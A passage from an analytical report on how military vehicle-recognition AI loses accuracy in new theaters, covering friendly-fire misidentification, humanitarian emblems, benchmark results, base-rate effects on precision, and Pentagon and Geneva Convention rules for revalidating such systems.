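*Is That T-72 Friendly?*, a US Army bulletin by Melfi and David, describes how American soldiers misidentified friendly vehicles in exercises at Hohenfels, Germany. In one exercise, a Lithuanian brigade commanded American, Lithuanian and Czech units. Both the allied side and the soldiers playing the enemy had T-72s, and American forward observers and helicopter crews repeatedly targeted the Czech tanks. In another exercise, an American brigade had more than 40 misidentifications, including several friendly BTRs that soldiers reported as hostile.

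The bulletin gives no count of correct identifications, so the 40 can't be turned into an error rate. The errors were human, but they are relevant to software because the soldiers had learned from examples that didn't match the job. The army's vehicle recognition test uses still pictures from the front and side, often of poor quality, while a drone operator sees vehicles from above and sometimes in infrared. The soldiers also assumed that anything of Soviet design was hostile. A model trained only on enemy T-72s might make the same error.

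The AI tools that some units tried at Hohenfels could distinguish tracked vehicles from wheeled ones, but not a tank from an infantry fighting vehicle, and they couldn't identify which country a vehicle belonged to. The bulletin doesn't name these tools, and newer ones may well do better. But even perfect recognition of vehicle types would not distinguish a Czech T-72 from a Russian one.

Melfi and David recommend updated vehicle profiles for each area of operations before every mission, and a second observer before anyone fires on the basis of drone video. For software, the equivalent would be a list of vehicle types used by both sides, for which the software's label alone is never enough to justify an attack. The operator would need other evidence of which side the vehicle is on, such as markings or allied position reports. Someone would have to revise the list whenever a new ally joined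 or an existing one bought different tanks.

### Medical and humanitarian emblems

A detector may classify an ambulance as an ordinary van. If the training labels include "van" but nothing for the symbol on an ambulance, the model isn't trained to distinguish marked vans from unmarked ones, and medical vehicles are effectively an unknown class. The red cross, red crescent and red crystal mark people and objects that the Geneva Conventions protect. Aid organizations also use their own logos, which differ from one theater to the next.

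Just Security's *A Feasible Precaution Ignored* argues that military datasets leave out humanitarian markings. Much battlefield footage shows combat and lawful targets at the front, so developers have many images of tanks and few of aid workers. The tests have the same gap. According to the article, the Pentagon does not specifically require targeting algorithms to recognize humanitarian workers and has no clear standard for measuring whether they do. Aid work can also resemble military activity, because aid workers often travel in convoys and armored vehicles, store supplies in guarded compounds, use a lot of radio equipment and stay in regular contact with armed groups.

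The claim about datasets is an inference, since armed forces rarely publish their training data. The article says only that the emblems "appear to be absent", and some classified datasets may include them. But the argument about testing holds whatever a dataset contains, because without a test nobody can tell whether a model has learned the emblems.

The article proposes a pass/fail test that a system fails if it recommends a strike when a protected emblem is present. It also proposes that commanders certify, before deployment, that someone has validated the system for the aid organizations and civilian conditions of their theater. One objection is that fighters could paint red crosses on their trucks. The article argues that such misuse is illegal but doesn't release the other side from its duty to protect civilians.

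The sensor may be a harder problem. CNA, an American research organization, analyzed more than 2,000 incidents of civilian harm for a 2023 paper and suggested that software could recognize protected symbols and alert operators who had missed them. It also noted that many modern battlefield sensors use infrared, which makes colored emblems harder to see. A red cross and the white paint around it can have almost the same temperature. Adding thousands of daylight photographs of ambulances to the training set would then do little to help a drone with a thermal camera recognize one at night. The army therefore has to compare the rows for sensors and protected objects together. If the sensor can't detect the emblem, the army needs another source, such as the locations that aid organizations report.

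Even a model that recognizes every emblem would protect only people who display one. Most civilians don't, and an operator used to emblem warnings might start to take the lack of a warning as a sign that a target is lawful. CNA found that most of the incidents involved poor knowledge of the civilian environment more generally, such as civilians near the target whom nobody had noticed.

### Ukrainian footage in other countries' models

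Ukraine is now the main source of recent combat imagery, and in 2026 it began opening this material to foreign developers. In March, its defense minister announced that allies would be able to train drone software on Ukrainian battlefield data (Reuters, *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies' AI models*, 2026). Britain signed an agreement in August for access to Avengers AI Labs, the Ukrainian training platform. By late September, the British defense ministry was inviting up to a dozen companies to propose uses (Livingstone, *Ukraine's deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies*, 2026). Denmark signed a letter of intent in November (Singsit, *Ukraine, Denmark agree on defence AI cooperation, Avengers Labs access*, 2026).

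The platform has more than 5 million labeled frames. Euromaidan Press' *9,000 drones, terabytes a day* (2026) quotes the minister as saying that the frames come from tens of thousands of combat flights. The UK government's *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning technology* adds that the data came from both daylight cameras and infrared sensors.

The American company Enabled Intelligence, which also labels data for the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, sells a separate collection of more than half a million hours of drone footage from Ukraine. Approved users in Ukraine, the United States and NATO countries can buy it. The company's chief executive, Peter Kant, says in DefenseScoop's *Data from 'half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage'* (2026) that buyers get "every weather condition, every terrain type". He did not say where the footage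 came from.

Kant's claim can't be literally true, since Ukraine has no tropical jungle and no large desert. But the data would be a good match for some wars. For a war in the Baltic states, it would already include snow, mud, forests and Russian armor, filmed by drones in combat. This is a big improvement on the MSTAR images from Alabama and Florida. In a war in the Persian Gulf or the South China Sea, the terrain, the climate and much of the enemy's equipment would be different.

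The larger gap is in data on civilians, and it could matter even in a war in a neighboring country. Officials' descriptions of the Avengers data mention tanks, artillery, air defense systems, infantry and drones, all of them military. These are summaries for the press, and the full list of labels may well include buses and tractors. But the footage comes from combat flights, which presumably went mostly to areas with enemy forces. A Baltic city in the first week of a war would be full of commuters, delivery vans and families trying to leave. It might also contain allied vehicles of the same types that Russian forces use in the Ukrainian footage.

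Foreign developers may find it hard to check any of this. Livingstone reports that Ukraine anonymizes the data, releases it after a delay and doesn't let British companies download it. UNITED24 Media's *How Ukraine's Exclusive War Data Trains AI* explains that developers don't handle the footage directly but submit their code to a secure platform for training. Ukraine has good reason for these restrictions, because footage that revealed a unit's position could get soldiers killed. But they make a British company depend heavily on the documentation Ukraine supplies. If anonymizing the data removes exact dates and coordinates, Ukraine could still give the month, the type of terrain and the number of images of each kind of civilian vehicle, which is most of what a comparison needs.

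One of the first British pilot projects is already combining Ukrainian data with buried fiber-optic cables that act as a sensor, to protect military bases in Britain from protesters and spies. The project doesn't use image recognition, but it applies the data in extremely different conditions, since few of the people who walk past a British base are hostile.

### Few targets among many civilians

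The last row of the table, the share of vehicles that are military, can do more damage than all the others, because precision depends on it as well as on the model. If m is that share, then

precision = (recall × m) / (recall × m + false-alarm rate × (1 − m))

A hypothetical detector has a recall of 90 percent and a false-alarm rate of 2 percent. At the front, where 500 of every 1,000 vehicles are military, it flags 450 of those and 10 of the 500 civilian vehicles, so 450 of 460 flags are correct, or 98 percent. After the army moves it to a populated area where only 20 of every 1,000 vehicles are military, it flags 18 of those and about 20 of the 980 civilian vehicles. Only 18 of about 38 flags are then correct, or about 48 percent, even though the recall and false-alarm rate have not changed.

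The false-alarm rate would probably change too, because a populated area has more civilian vehicles and more kinds of them, some of which the model may never have seen. If the rate rises from 2 to 6 percent, the detector flags about 59 civilian vehicles, and only 18 of its roughly 77 flags, or 23 percent, are correct.

The two changes multiply, which is easier to see from the ratio of right flags to wrong ones:

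right flags / wrong flags = (recall / false-alarm rate) × (military vehicles / civilian vehicles)

At the front, the ratio of correct detections to false alarms was 45 to 1. Moving the system to the new theater divides that ratio by 49, and tripling the false-alarm rate divides it by another 3. Better recall would hardly help, because even finding all 20 military vehicles would raise precision only from 48 to about 51 percent at the original false-alarm rate. To get back to 98 percent, developers would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 2 percent to about 0.04 percent.

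An army planning a deployment won't know m exactly, but it can try a range. If between 1 and 5 percent of the vehicles in an area are military and the detector's false-alarm rate stays at 2 percent, its precision would be between about 31 and 70 percent. The assumption about the false-alarm rate is the weak point, because analysts can use a written comparison to find reasons to expect more false alarms, such as unfamiliar trucks or a new sensor, but not to determine whether the new rate will be 3 percent or 30.

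## Estimating how far accuracy will fall

Researchers measure the loss of accuracy by training a model under one set of conditions, changing a condition, and testing the model on images whose contents they know. Accuracy is the share of images that the model labels correctly. An army has more need of the false-alarm rate, which is how often the model flags something that isn't a target. The usual radar tests can't measure that rate because every image contains a vehicle from the model's list. They show how often the model mistakes one vehicle for another, but not how often it would flag a barn or an empty field. MSTAR includes a decoy object, but *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery* (2020), a survey, notes that the vast majority of studies leave it out.

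### Radar images from a new angle

In the most common of MSTAR's harder tests, researchers train a system on images from a radar looking down at 17 degrees and test it on images taken at 30. Published methods average 98 percent accuracy on this test, according to the survey. At 45 degrees the average is 76 percent, and individual methods range from 36 to 92. Changes to the vehicles themselves reduce accuracy only slightly. *When Deep Learning Meets Multi-Task Learning in SAR ATR* (2023) reports 98 percent accuracy on BMP-2s and T-72s in different configurations, and 94 percent when the radar angle changes to 30 degrees.

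These scores come from a handful of vehicle types on similar ground. *ATRNet-STAR* (2025) introduces a harder benchmark. A radar on a drone recorded 40 types of civilian vehicle in a city, a factory area, woodland, sandstone terrain and bare soil. The table shows how two of the strongest classifiers performed when one condition changed. ConvNeXt is a general vision network pretrained on photographs, and SARATR-X is a large model pretrained on radar images.

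| Change between training and test | ConvNeXt accuracy | SARATR-X accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 96% |
| Radar frequency band | 88% | 89% |
| Polarization (orientation of the radar waves) | 83% | 85% |
| Look-down angle, from 15 degrees to 30, 45 and 60 | 43% | 40% |
| Side of the vehicle facing the radar | 21% | 26% |
| Scene, from open ground to city, factory and woodland | 17% | 20% |

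A new frequency band lowers accuracy by a few percentage points, while a new scene removes most of the model's usefulness. Random guessing among 40 types would be correct 2.5 percent of the time.

*How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, 2026) studied the look-down angle more closely on the same benchmark. Every model was trained on 230 images per vehicle type, so differences in accuracy could come only from the angles. Accuracy was mostly between 70 and 90 percent at the training angles. It averaged 57 percent when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39 percent at 30 degrees and 26 percent at 45.

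Training on a wider variety of angles did not improve accuracy when the number of images stayed fixed. Models trained on images taken at 30 degrees and tested at 45 scored 71 percent. Replacing half of their training images with ones taken at 60 degrees left the score unchanged, and replacing half with ones taken at 15 degrees lowered it to 64 percent. A developer who can collect only a few new images should take them at the angle from which the system will view targets in the new theater. Adding images from more angles, instead of swapping them in, might still help, but Shaya didn't test this.

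The effect of a change in angle on accuracy differs widely between the two benchmarks. MSTAR classifiers are 98 percent accurate after a change of 13 degrees, while Shaya's are 57 percent accurate after a change of 15. The tasks differ in the number of vehicle types, how alike the vehicles are, the scenes and the amount of training data, and any of these could explain the gap. An army therefore can't use the drop measured in one paper to predict how far its own detector's accuracy will fall.

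### How much of the score comes from the background

The backgrounds in MSTAR images contain clues to the vehicle type. In *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) measured how much classifiers rely on the background. They divided each image into vehicle, shadow and background, replaced the regions with noise in every combination, and recorded how the score for the correct category changed. Across eight networks, the background contributed 27 to 50 percent of the result.

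Shaya ran a more direct test, blanking out the center of each image and leaving only a frame of ground 16 pixels wide. A network trained and tested on these frames still identified the right vehicle 73 percent of the time. Accuracy with the full images was 99 percent, and guessing would give 10 percent.

A change of scene reveals the problem. Shaya trained ConvNeXt on the benchmark's open scenes and tested it in the city, the factory area and the woodland:

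| What the network sees | New images of the training scenes | New scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 97% | 23% |
| Background only | 76% | 7% |
| Vehicle only | 95% | 31% |

The background was a good clue in the scenes the network was trained on but nearly worthless in new ones. Hiding it raised accuracy in the new scenes by 8 points, so it had been misleading the network there. *Background Debiased SAR Target Recognition via Causal Interventional Regularizer* (2023) reports a similar benefit on MSTAR from training on the vehicle alone.

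But background reliance explains only part of the drop, because the accuracy of the network given only the vehicle also fell from 95 to 31 percent. Buildings and trees hide parts of a vehicle and add their own echoes, so the vehicle itself looks different. The "vehicle only" images also included some ground, since Shaya's square was 80 pixels wide and a typical vehicle's outline was about 45. Cutting out the background more precisely might recover a few more points, but it can't restore the hidden parts of the vehicle.

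Accuracy in one type of new scene can also be far below the average for all of them. In the original benchmark, SARATR-X scored 20 percent across all the new scenes but under 3 percent in woodland. ConvNeXt scored 4 percent in woodland, while Shaya's version of the same network, trained with slightly different settings, scored 20 percent. If training settings can change the woodland score that much, a developer can't predict it just from knowing which network is used.

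### New images of some vehicles but not others

An army may have time before a deployment to collect images at the new angle for most of the vehicles on its list, but not all. Shaya simulated this by giving a network images of 30 vehicle types at both the old and new angles, and of the other 10 types at the old angle only.

The network identified the missing types less accurately than if it had been trained on no images from the new angle. Accuracy on them fell from 41 to 29 percent with a gap of 30 degrees, and from 22 to 9 percent with a gap of 45 degrees. In the 45-degree case, the network assigned 90 percent of their images to one of the 30 types it had been trained on at that angle, compared with the 75 percent expected from random guessing. Shaya attributes this to the network learning to treat the look of the new angle as a sign that the vehicle belongs to one of those 30 types.

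This is worrying for a hurried deployment, in which an army would naturally collect images of enemy tanks first and civilian trucks later, if at all. The experiment suggests that the new tank images could make the software more likely to mistake a truck for a tank, but it doesn't prove this, because all 40 types were civilian. Shaya also describes the wrong answers as confident, but gives no confidence scores.

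### Satellite images across years and continents

The best-known test of this kind for satellite images is fMoW-WILDS, part of the benchmark collection in *WILDS* (2020). A model sorts images into 62 kinds of building or land use, such as shopping malls and road bridges. It trains on images from 2002 to 2013 and is tested on images from 2016 to 2018. Every continent in the test also appears in the training data, so this is a milder change than a move to an unfamiliar country.

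A standard network's accuracy fell from 60 percent on the earlier years to 53 percent on the later ones, and to 48 percent on the last year alone. In Africa it fell from 69 to 32 percent. Accuracy fell by only 3 points in Europe and 6 in the Americas, so the overall average gave little sign of how large the drop in Africa was.

The earlier scores showed no sign of this. Accuracy in Africa was one of the two highest before 2013, although the region had little training data. Oceania also had little training data, yet its accuracy stayed the highest of the five regions. *WILDS* suggests that Africa may have changed more over those years and that it has a different mix of buildings, with far more single homes and fewer recreational facilities. A new satellite sensor that entered service in 2014 was probably not the main cause, because accuracy declined gradually instead of dropping when the sensor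 arrived.

To check whether the later images were simply harder, the researchers trained a second model, replacing half of the older training images with ones from 2013 to 2018. Its accuracy on the later years was 57 percent overall and 49 percent in its worst region, up from 32 percent for the first model. Most of the loss in the worst region therefore came from the age of the training data, and recent images could recover part of that loss. Three training methods designed to cope with changed conditions did no better than ordinary training.

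### Countries, seasons and darkness

In another test in *WILDS*, a detector must find heads of wheat in photographs of fields, a task somewhat like finding small vehicles under cover. The detector trains on European images and is tested on 21 sets of photographs from Mexico, the United States, Canada and Australia. Accuracy averaged 50 percent, against 63 percent for a detector that had also trained on images from the test fields. The loss ranged from 1 point in a Canadian set to 31 points in an American one, so knowing only that a detector will be used in another country is not enough to estimate how much accuracy it will lose. The researchers couldn't tell which of the things that vary with location (the sensor, the wheat variety, the planting) caused the loss.

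Losses measured with one sensor are also a poor guide to losses with another. Most of the drone flights for the ATRNet-STAR benchmark took place at night, which hardly affects radar because it provides its own illumination. A daylight camera gets no image at night. An infrared camera detects heat, and the contrast between a parked vehicle and the ground changes through the day and can disappear around dawn and dusk, when both have about the same temperature. A detector that learned to recognize vehicles by their bright engines may then miss them.

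Drone tests need care because several conditions tend to change together. A drone that flies higher sees smaller vehicles and often views them more steeply. In the ATRNet-STAR flights, the steeper angles mostly came with greater heights, so those data can't be used to measure how height alone affects accuracy. The flights also avoided rain, so the benchmark can't be used to estimate the effect of bad weather. To separate these effects, a developer would have to film the same vehicles at the same sites in several seasons, at different hours, and at two heights for each angle. Otherwise, the developer would have only a figure like Maven's for snow, with no indication of what else differed on those days.

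### Large pretrained models

Developers now usually start with a large model that has learned general features from a huge collection of images, then fine-tune it by training it further on their own data. A model trained on images of snow, cities and forests might perform better in a new theater.

So far, the benefit of pretraining on radar images has depended on which conditions change. The ATRNet-STAR benchmark allows a fairly clean comparison because it tests two models with the same architecture, SARATR-X and HiViT, of which only SARATR-X was pretrained on radar images. SARATR-X reached 85 percent accuracy under a new polarization, compared with 67 percent for HiViT, but only 20 percent in a new scene, compared with 16 percent for HiViT.

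Shaya found that pretraining on radar images may even encourage a model to rely on the background. SARATR-X and ConvNeXt did equally well on whole images, but with the vehicle blanked out, SARATR-X was 4 to 6 points more accurate, so it had learned more from the background. SARATR-X was trained to fill in missing parts of radar images, which may have taught it a lot about the texture of terrain. Shaya compared only these two models, so the result may not hold for other radar models.

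Pretraining helps most when labeled images are scarce. Inkawhich (2023), in *A Global Model Approach to Robust Few-Shot SAR Automatic Target Recognition*, pretrained a network at the US Air Force Research Laboratory on about 100,000 unlabeled radar images, 90 percent of them showing ships. A simple classifier on top of this network then learned four MSTAR vehicles from 25 images each at 17 degrees. At 30 degrees it scored 82 percent, against 76 percent for the best network trained from scratch. The pretraining helped even though most of its images showed ships, but the classifier still got nearly one answer in five wrong.

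Much of the work on ordinary photographs and satellite images uses CLIP, a vision-language model trained on images and their captions. Models of this type can be unusually robust to new conditions when used without fine-tuning, and ordinary fine-tuning tends to reduce this robustness. Fine-tuning is sometimes necessary, though, because on the more specialized *WILDS* tests an untuned CLIP does worse than a network trained for the task. *Feed Two Birds with One Scone* (2025) reports that fine-tuning four versions of CLIP on fMoW-WILDS, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model's behavior, gave consistently better accuracy across new places and years. Newer models have therefore overtaken the 2020 scores, and an army should not take Africa's 32 percent as a forecast for a current system. However, a higher average does not show how well a model does in its worst region.

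### The Ben-David bound

Theory offers a guarantee of a kind. The computer scientist Shai Ben-David and colleagues proved a limit on how badly a model can do in a new setting:

error in new setting ≤ error in old setting + ½ d + λ

The result is for a model that sorts inputs into two categories, such as "target" and "not a target". The divergence, d, measures how much the old and new images differ, using the family of models that the developer is choosing from. Any two models in the family disagree at some rate on old images and at some rate on new ones. The term ½ d is the largest difference between those two rates for any pair, so it lies between 0 and 1. The last term, λ, is the lowest total error, old plus new, that any single model in the family could achieve.

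For a modern network, the bound is usually too loose to be useful. Large networks are so flexible that some pair of them will probably agree on nearly all desert images and disagree on nearly all snowy ones, which makes ½ d close to 1. Suppose a detector has an error of 2 percent in the desert, λ is 3 percent, and ½ d is 95 percent. The upper bound on its error in the snow is then 100 percent, even though the detector might do very well there.

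No one can calculate the bound reliably either. *OT on the Map* (Zhang, Betti and colleagues, 2026) notes that divergences of this type are often infeasible to compute, because doing so would require a search through all pairs of models. λ also depends on the correct labels in the new theater, which nobody has yet. It can be large under concept shift, because no single model whose only input is the vehicle can then be right in both places.

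Even a tight bound would not be enough to certify a weapon, because it limits the total number of errors but not the share that are civilian vehicles flagged as targets. If the error rate in a populated area is at most 5 percent, and 20 of every 1,000 vehicles there are military, the system could still make 50 mistakes per 1,000 vehicles, and all 50 could be civilian vehicles flagged as targets.

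### Accuracy on a line

A more practical approach is to test many models in both the old and new settings and plot each model's two scores against each other. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) found that the points often fall close to a line, even across very different kinds of model. Where this holds, a developer can predict another model's score in the new setting from its score in the old one, and the model that scores best in the old setting will also score best in the new one.

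The pattern doesn't hold for every change in conditions. *Accuracy on the Line* found weaker correlations in some cases, including images of tissue from different hospitals. Among the ten radar classifiers in the ATRNet-STAR benchmark, accuracy under familiar conditions has a correlation of about 0.88 with accuracy under a new polarization, where 1 would be a perfect line. Its correlation with accuracy in new scenes is about 0.02, which is effectively no relationship. ConvNeXt scored 96 percent in familiar conditions and 17 percent in new scenes, while HDANet, which also learns to outline the vehicle, scored 89 and 34 percent. An army that chose between these two by their standard scores would have bought the one that did half as well in a city. Ten classifiers are a small sample, but the difference between the two correlations is large enough that it is hard to dismiss.

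A more basic limitation for anyone planning a deployment is that drawing the line requires testing several models on labeled images from the new theater. A developer who had those images could test the actual system on them.

### Why unlabeled local images are not enough

Armies can often get plenty of images of a new theater long before anyone has labeled them. It would be convenient to run the detector on those images and work out its accuracy from what it does. Without further assumptions this is impossible, and the reason is simple. If f(x) is the label that the model gives to image x, then

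accuracy = sum over all images x of p(x) × p(y = f(x) | x)

The unlabeled images can be used to estimate p(x), how common each kind of image is, but not p(y|x), the chance that a given label is right for an image. Suppose a detector flags 100 vehicles as enemy tanks, and they are either all Russian T-72s or all Czech ones. The images and the detector's labels and confidence scores are the same in both cases, but its precision is 100 percent if the tanks are Russian and zero if they are Czech. Its precision therefore can't be calculated from the images and outputs alone.

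Every method for estimating accuracy without labels assumes something about how the theater has changed. One assumption is pure covariate shift, in which the mix of images changes but p(y|x), the probability of each label given an image, stays the same. A developer can then estimate accuracy from the old theater's labeled images by giving more weight to the kinds that are more common in the new one. If 5 percent of the old images show snow and half of the new ones do, each old snow image counts ten times as much as it did before. This fails when none of the old images show snow, because there are no snow images to weight.

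Another assumption is pure base-rate shift, in which each kind of object looks the same as before and only the proportions change. If a detector's recall is 90 percent and its false-alarm rate 2 percent, the share of vehicles it flags reveals the share that is military:

military share = (flagged share − 0.02) / (0.90 − 0.02)

If the system flags 3.8 percent of the vehicles in an area and its error rates have not changed, about 2 percent of the vehicles are military and its precision is about 48 percent. But the developer would see the same count if there were no military vehicles in the area and unfamiliar trucks had raised the false-alarm rate to 3.8 percent, in which case precision would be zero.

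The model's average confidence is also a good estimate of its accuracy only if its scores remain reliable in the new conditions. Otherwise, confidence can be far higher than accuracy, as it was in the Air Force's missile-detection program.

*Chaos Is a LADDER* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes a subtler assumption, that places which look alike also have similar rules for what an image means. Its method trains a separate classifier for each old location, then uses unlabeled images of the new place to decide which to trust most. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues report better accuracy than with several alternatives, including on fMoW-WILDS. The assumption is reasonable for wildlife or land use, but in war two neighboring valleys can look identical while the same kind of pickup truck belongs to farmers in one and fighters in the other.

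Zhang and colleagues calculate a distance between two regions rather than an accuracy figure. They use a model that has learned what different parts of the world look like, and work from the features of the regions' images or from their coordinates alone. They compare this distance with how much accuracy models lose when moved from one region to the other. On satellite images from 25 countries, the rank correlation between distance and loss was about 0.65. On photographs of everyday objects from 19 countries, it was only 0.34. Geographic distance generally predicted the loss less well. A correlation of 0.65 is good enough to decide which of several regions to test first, but far too weak to predict that a detector will lose 10 points in one place and 20 in another.

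### Ruling a system out before local testing

These methods are much better at disqualifying a system than at approving one. If a detector fails when developers change the scene in their own data, an army has good reason not to send it to a new theater, where the scene and several other things will change at once. *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (2024) proposes a similar check that needs no new data. It searches the existing test images for the subgroup on which the model does worst. A detector that can't recognize vans at dusk at home probably won't recognize them abroad. Passing such a check is weaker evidence that a system will work in a new place. For example, a search of the older fMoW-WILDS images by continent would have shown Africa as one of the continents where the model was least likely to fail.

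An army can also roughly rank the changes it faces before any local test. The radar results suggest that scene and viewing angle should rank above frequency band. Because the angle of a radar image is always known, Shaya recommends comparing it with the nearest training angle for each vehicle type and passing the image to an analyst when the gap is large. The comparison requires only records that a well-run program already has.

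An army can't work out in advance the number that matters most for civilians, the false-alarm rate among the vehicles and people actually there. The benchmarks mostly don't measure it, the Ben-David bound is too loose to limit it, and unlabeled images are consistent with many values. The army also can't know which group will fare worst. An estimate of accuracy for a new theater is therefore only as reliable as its assumptions, and whoever presents one to a commander should state them alongside the number.

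## Deciding when a system must be revalidated

Revalidation means retesting a system on evidence from new conditions before relying on it in them. It takes time, test sites and labeled images, so no army will do it every time the weather changes. Armies therefore need triggers that make retesting compulsory. Several military and legal rules already contain one, but most depend on a word such as "substantially" or "new", and the people who interpret it are often the ones who want to field the system.

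### The operating envelope

Any trigger for revalidation needs a baseline, and the most useful one is the operating envelope, the stated conditions in which a system has been shown to work. Aircraft have envelopes of speed and altitude, and developers of driverless cars use a similar concept called an operational design domain. For a vehicle detector on a drone, the envelope might specify one model of infrared camera, heights of 200 to 500 meters, snow-covered farmland, a list of 14 vehicle types, and traffic that is at least 30 percent military.

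A unit in the field has to be able to check each of these. Height is easy to check because the drone measures it. The military share of traffic is much harder, but a rough count from a few hours of video would be enough to tell 30 percent from 1 percent.

A system's operating envelope should list the conditions in which it was tested, not those the buyer wanted it to handle. It should not include "all weather, day and night" unless somebody tested the detector in fog at night. It should also list the combinations of conditions tested, such as snow at night, and not just each condition separately.

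If an approval is valid only inside the envelope, the envelope becomes a legal limit as well as an engineering one. A commander who uses the detector outside it then has no permission to do so and no evidence that the detector works there.

### What the Pentagon's directive requires

The main American policy on autonomy in weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012 and, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026), last updated in January 2023. The updated version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires "realistic" testing to give sufficient confidence that weapons will "function as anticipated in realistic operational environments against adaptive adversaries". It calls for unintended engagements to fall to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives" but sets no error rate, so officials must decide what is acceptable.

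Three provisions deal with changed conditions. The best known concerns autonomous weapons, which select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Three senior officials must approve most of these weapons before formal development and again before fielding. A modified version needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from those already approved, in a way that puts it outside the scope of the approval.

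After a weapon is fielded, the service that owns it must also monitor it to identify when changes in its design or "operational environment" require additional testing. This requirement includes semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected. Regional commanders must use weapons in ways consistent with the weapons' "design, testing, certification" and approval.

The directive may not require a new senior review when an army sends an unchanged, already fielded weapon to another region. The review covers "modified versions" and variants of approved weapons, and it takes place before fielding, so the army's lawyers could argue that nobody has modified or fielded anything. The duties to monitor and to stay within the tested use would still apply, but neither requires the approval of three senior officials.

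Many systems don't need the senior review. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt, and so are supervised weapons that defend bases from sudden attacks by targeting equipment such as incoming missiles. A Patriot battery like those in Iraq in 2003 would probably be exempt, although a change in air traffic contributed to what went wrong there. The directive doesn't cover unarmed platforms or systems that aren't weapons, so it doesn't apply to a tool that only marks drone video for analysts.

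Whether a weapon counts as autonomous or semi-autonomous can depend on how people use it. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) notes that some weapons can operate autonomously but count as semi-autonomous only because of doctrine and policy. The article also finds it unclear how narrowly an operator must define a group of targets. The directive's glossary is clearer on this than the article suggests. A particular formation of tanks qualifies, but a model of tank does not, so a munition sent to destroy any T-72 it finds is autonomous. The article's harder case is a drone swarm sent after one formation that scatters before the swarm arrives.

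A Pentagon official told NOTUS, in *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that a human operator "has always been in the loop" when the military uses autonomous capabilities. The directive requires only "appropriate levels of human judgment". If the official is right and the operator selects every target, these weapons are all semi-autonomous in practice, and the rule on substantially different environments has rarely or never applied to them.

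The deputy defense secretary can also waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need", which is when an army is most likely to be moving weapons to a new war. AGORA, a database of AI laws, lists a section on notification of these waivers under *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*. The Pentagon does not comment on the review of any particular weapon, a spokesperson told DefenseScoop (2023), so outsiders can't tell how it has interpreted "substantially differ".

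### The rewrite ordered in June 2026

On June 5, 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and then review it every year. The yearly review covers only the policy, so it doesn't require anyone to retest a weapon. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) calls for "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" but also requires testing, evaluation, validation and verification. The Pentagon is left to decide whether revalidation is an unnecessary barrier.

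The memorandum defines robustness as maintaining a level of performance in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions". One could read this as requiring tests outside those conditions, which would be stricter than the 2023 text. A program manager under time pressure could also read it as permission to use a system outside those conditions, because a robust system should still work there. The memorandum also required agencies to submit standard testing methods within 120 days, and those methods could settle which reading applies.

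A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat and Marine Corps veteran, objected in a letter to the defense secretary. Gallego (2026) warned that weaker safeguards could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths, and questioned whether anyone had analyzed the risks of rewriting the policy on this schedule. He added that an enemy might manipulate hastily fielded systems to cause such incidents, hoping that the host country would then close its bases or airspace to American forces. How a system performs around local allies and civilians is therefore a military concern as well as a humanitarian one. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* reports that he wanted answers by June 26. He had received none when he spoke to NOTUS about a week after writing.

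The case for faster fielding is that delay does harm. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper by two researchers at the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture", because Russia learns from every autonomous weapon it uses in Ukraine and the United States can't learn as much by deliberating. Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, told NOTUS that a policy on this technology may be out of date within six months. Michael Horowitz, who was responsible for the 2023 update, was not especially worried about another update because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons.

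These are good arguments against slow paperwork, but they don't show that an army can skip tests in a new environment. CSIS wants the experiments done in training and exercises, with systematic evaluation of where the systems fail, which means more and earlier testing. Horowitz is right that soldiers want weapons that work, but a detector that finds every tank and also flags many civilian trucks may look reliable to the unit using it, particularly if nobody checks the trucks afterwards.

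The 90 days ended on September 3. An opinion article from that week, the Washington Examiner's *Trump's AI mandate*, still described the update as forthcoming, and no new version appears to be public as of early December, though the Pentagon may have finished one without releasing it. The 2023 wording is therefore still the latest that outsiders can apply, and the tests its replacement will require are unknown. Meanwhile, the Pentagon is setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command, which it wants in initial operation by October 1, 2027. None of the milestones that Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* concerns testing.

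Congress may set some of the rules for revalidation by law. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, describes a draft defense bill that would write the 2023 review process and testing criteria into statute. Most of this language is from the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed. The House version, which the House Armed Services Committee lists as a section on updating policy, leaves more to the Pentagon. Liang also reports that the Pentagon's budget request would cut funding for its operational test office by two-thirds. The directive relies on that office to set standards for monitoring fielded weapons, so the cut could weaken the trigger for revalidation even if the policy stays the same.

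### When a changed weapon counts as new

Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires states to review the legality of any "new weapon, means or method of warfare". They must determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". The article doesn't define "new" or mention retesting, and states don't have to publish their reviews.

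Lawyers disagree about whether a trained detector counts as new when an army moves it. On the narrow view, it remains the same system, just as a rifle remains the same weapon when soldiers carry it into a desert. The duty of precautions already applies to each attack, and a new review for every deployment would overwhelm the few lawyers who do this work. Battlefield technology also changes faster than military procedures, which *Winning by the Rules* (Wood and Hamilton, 2026) treats as well known.

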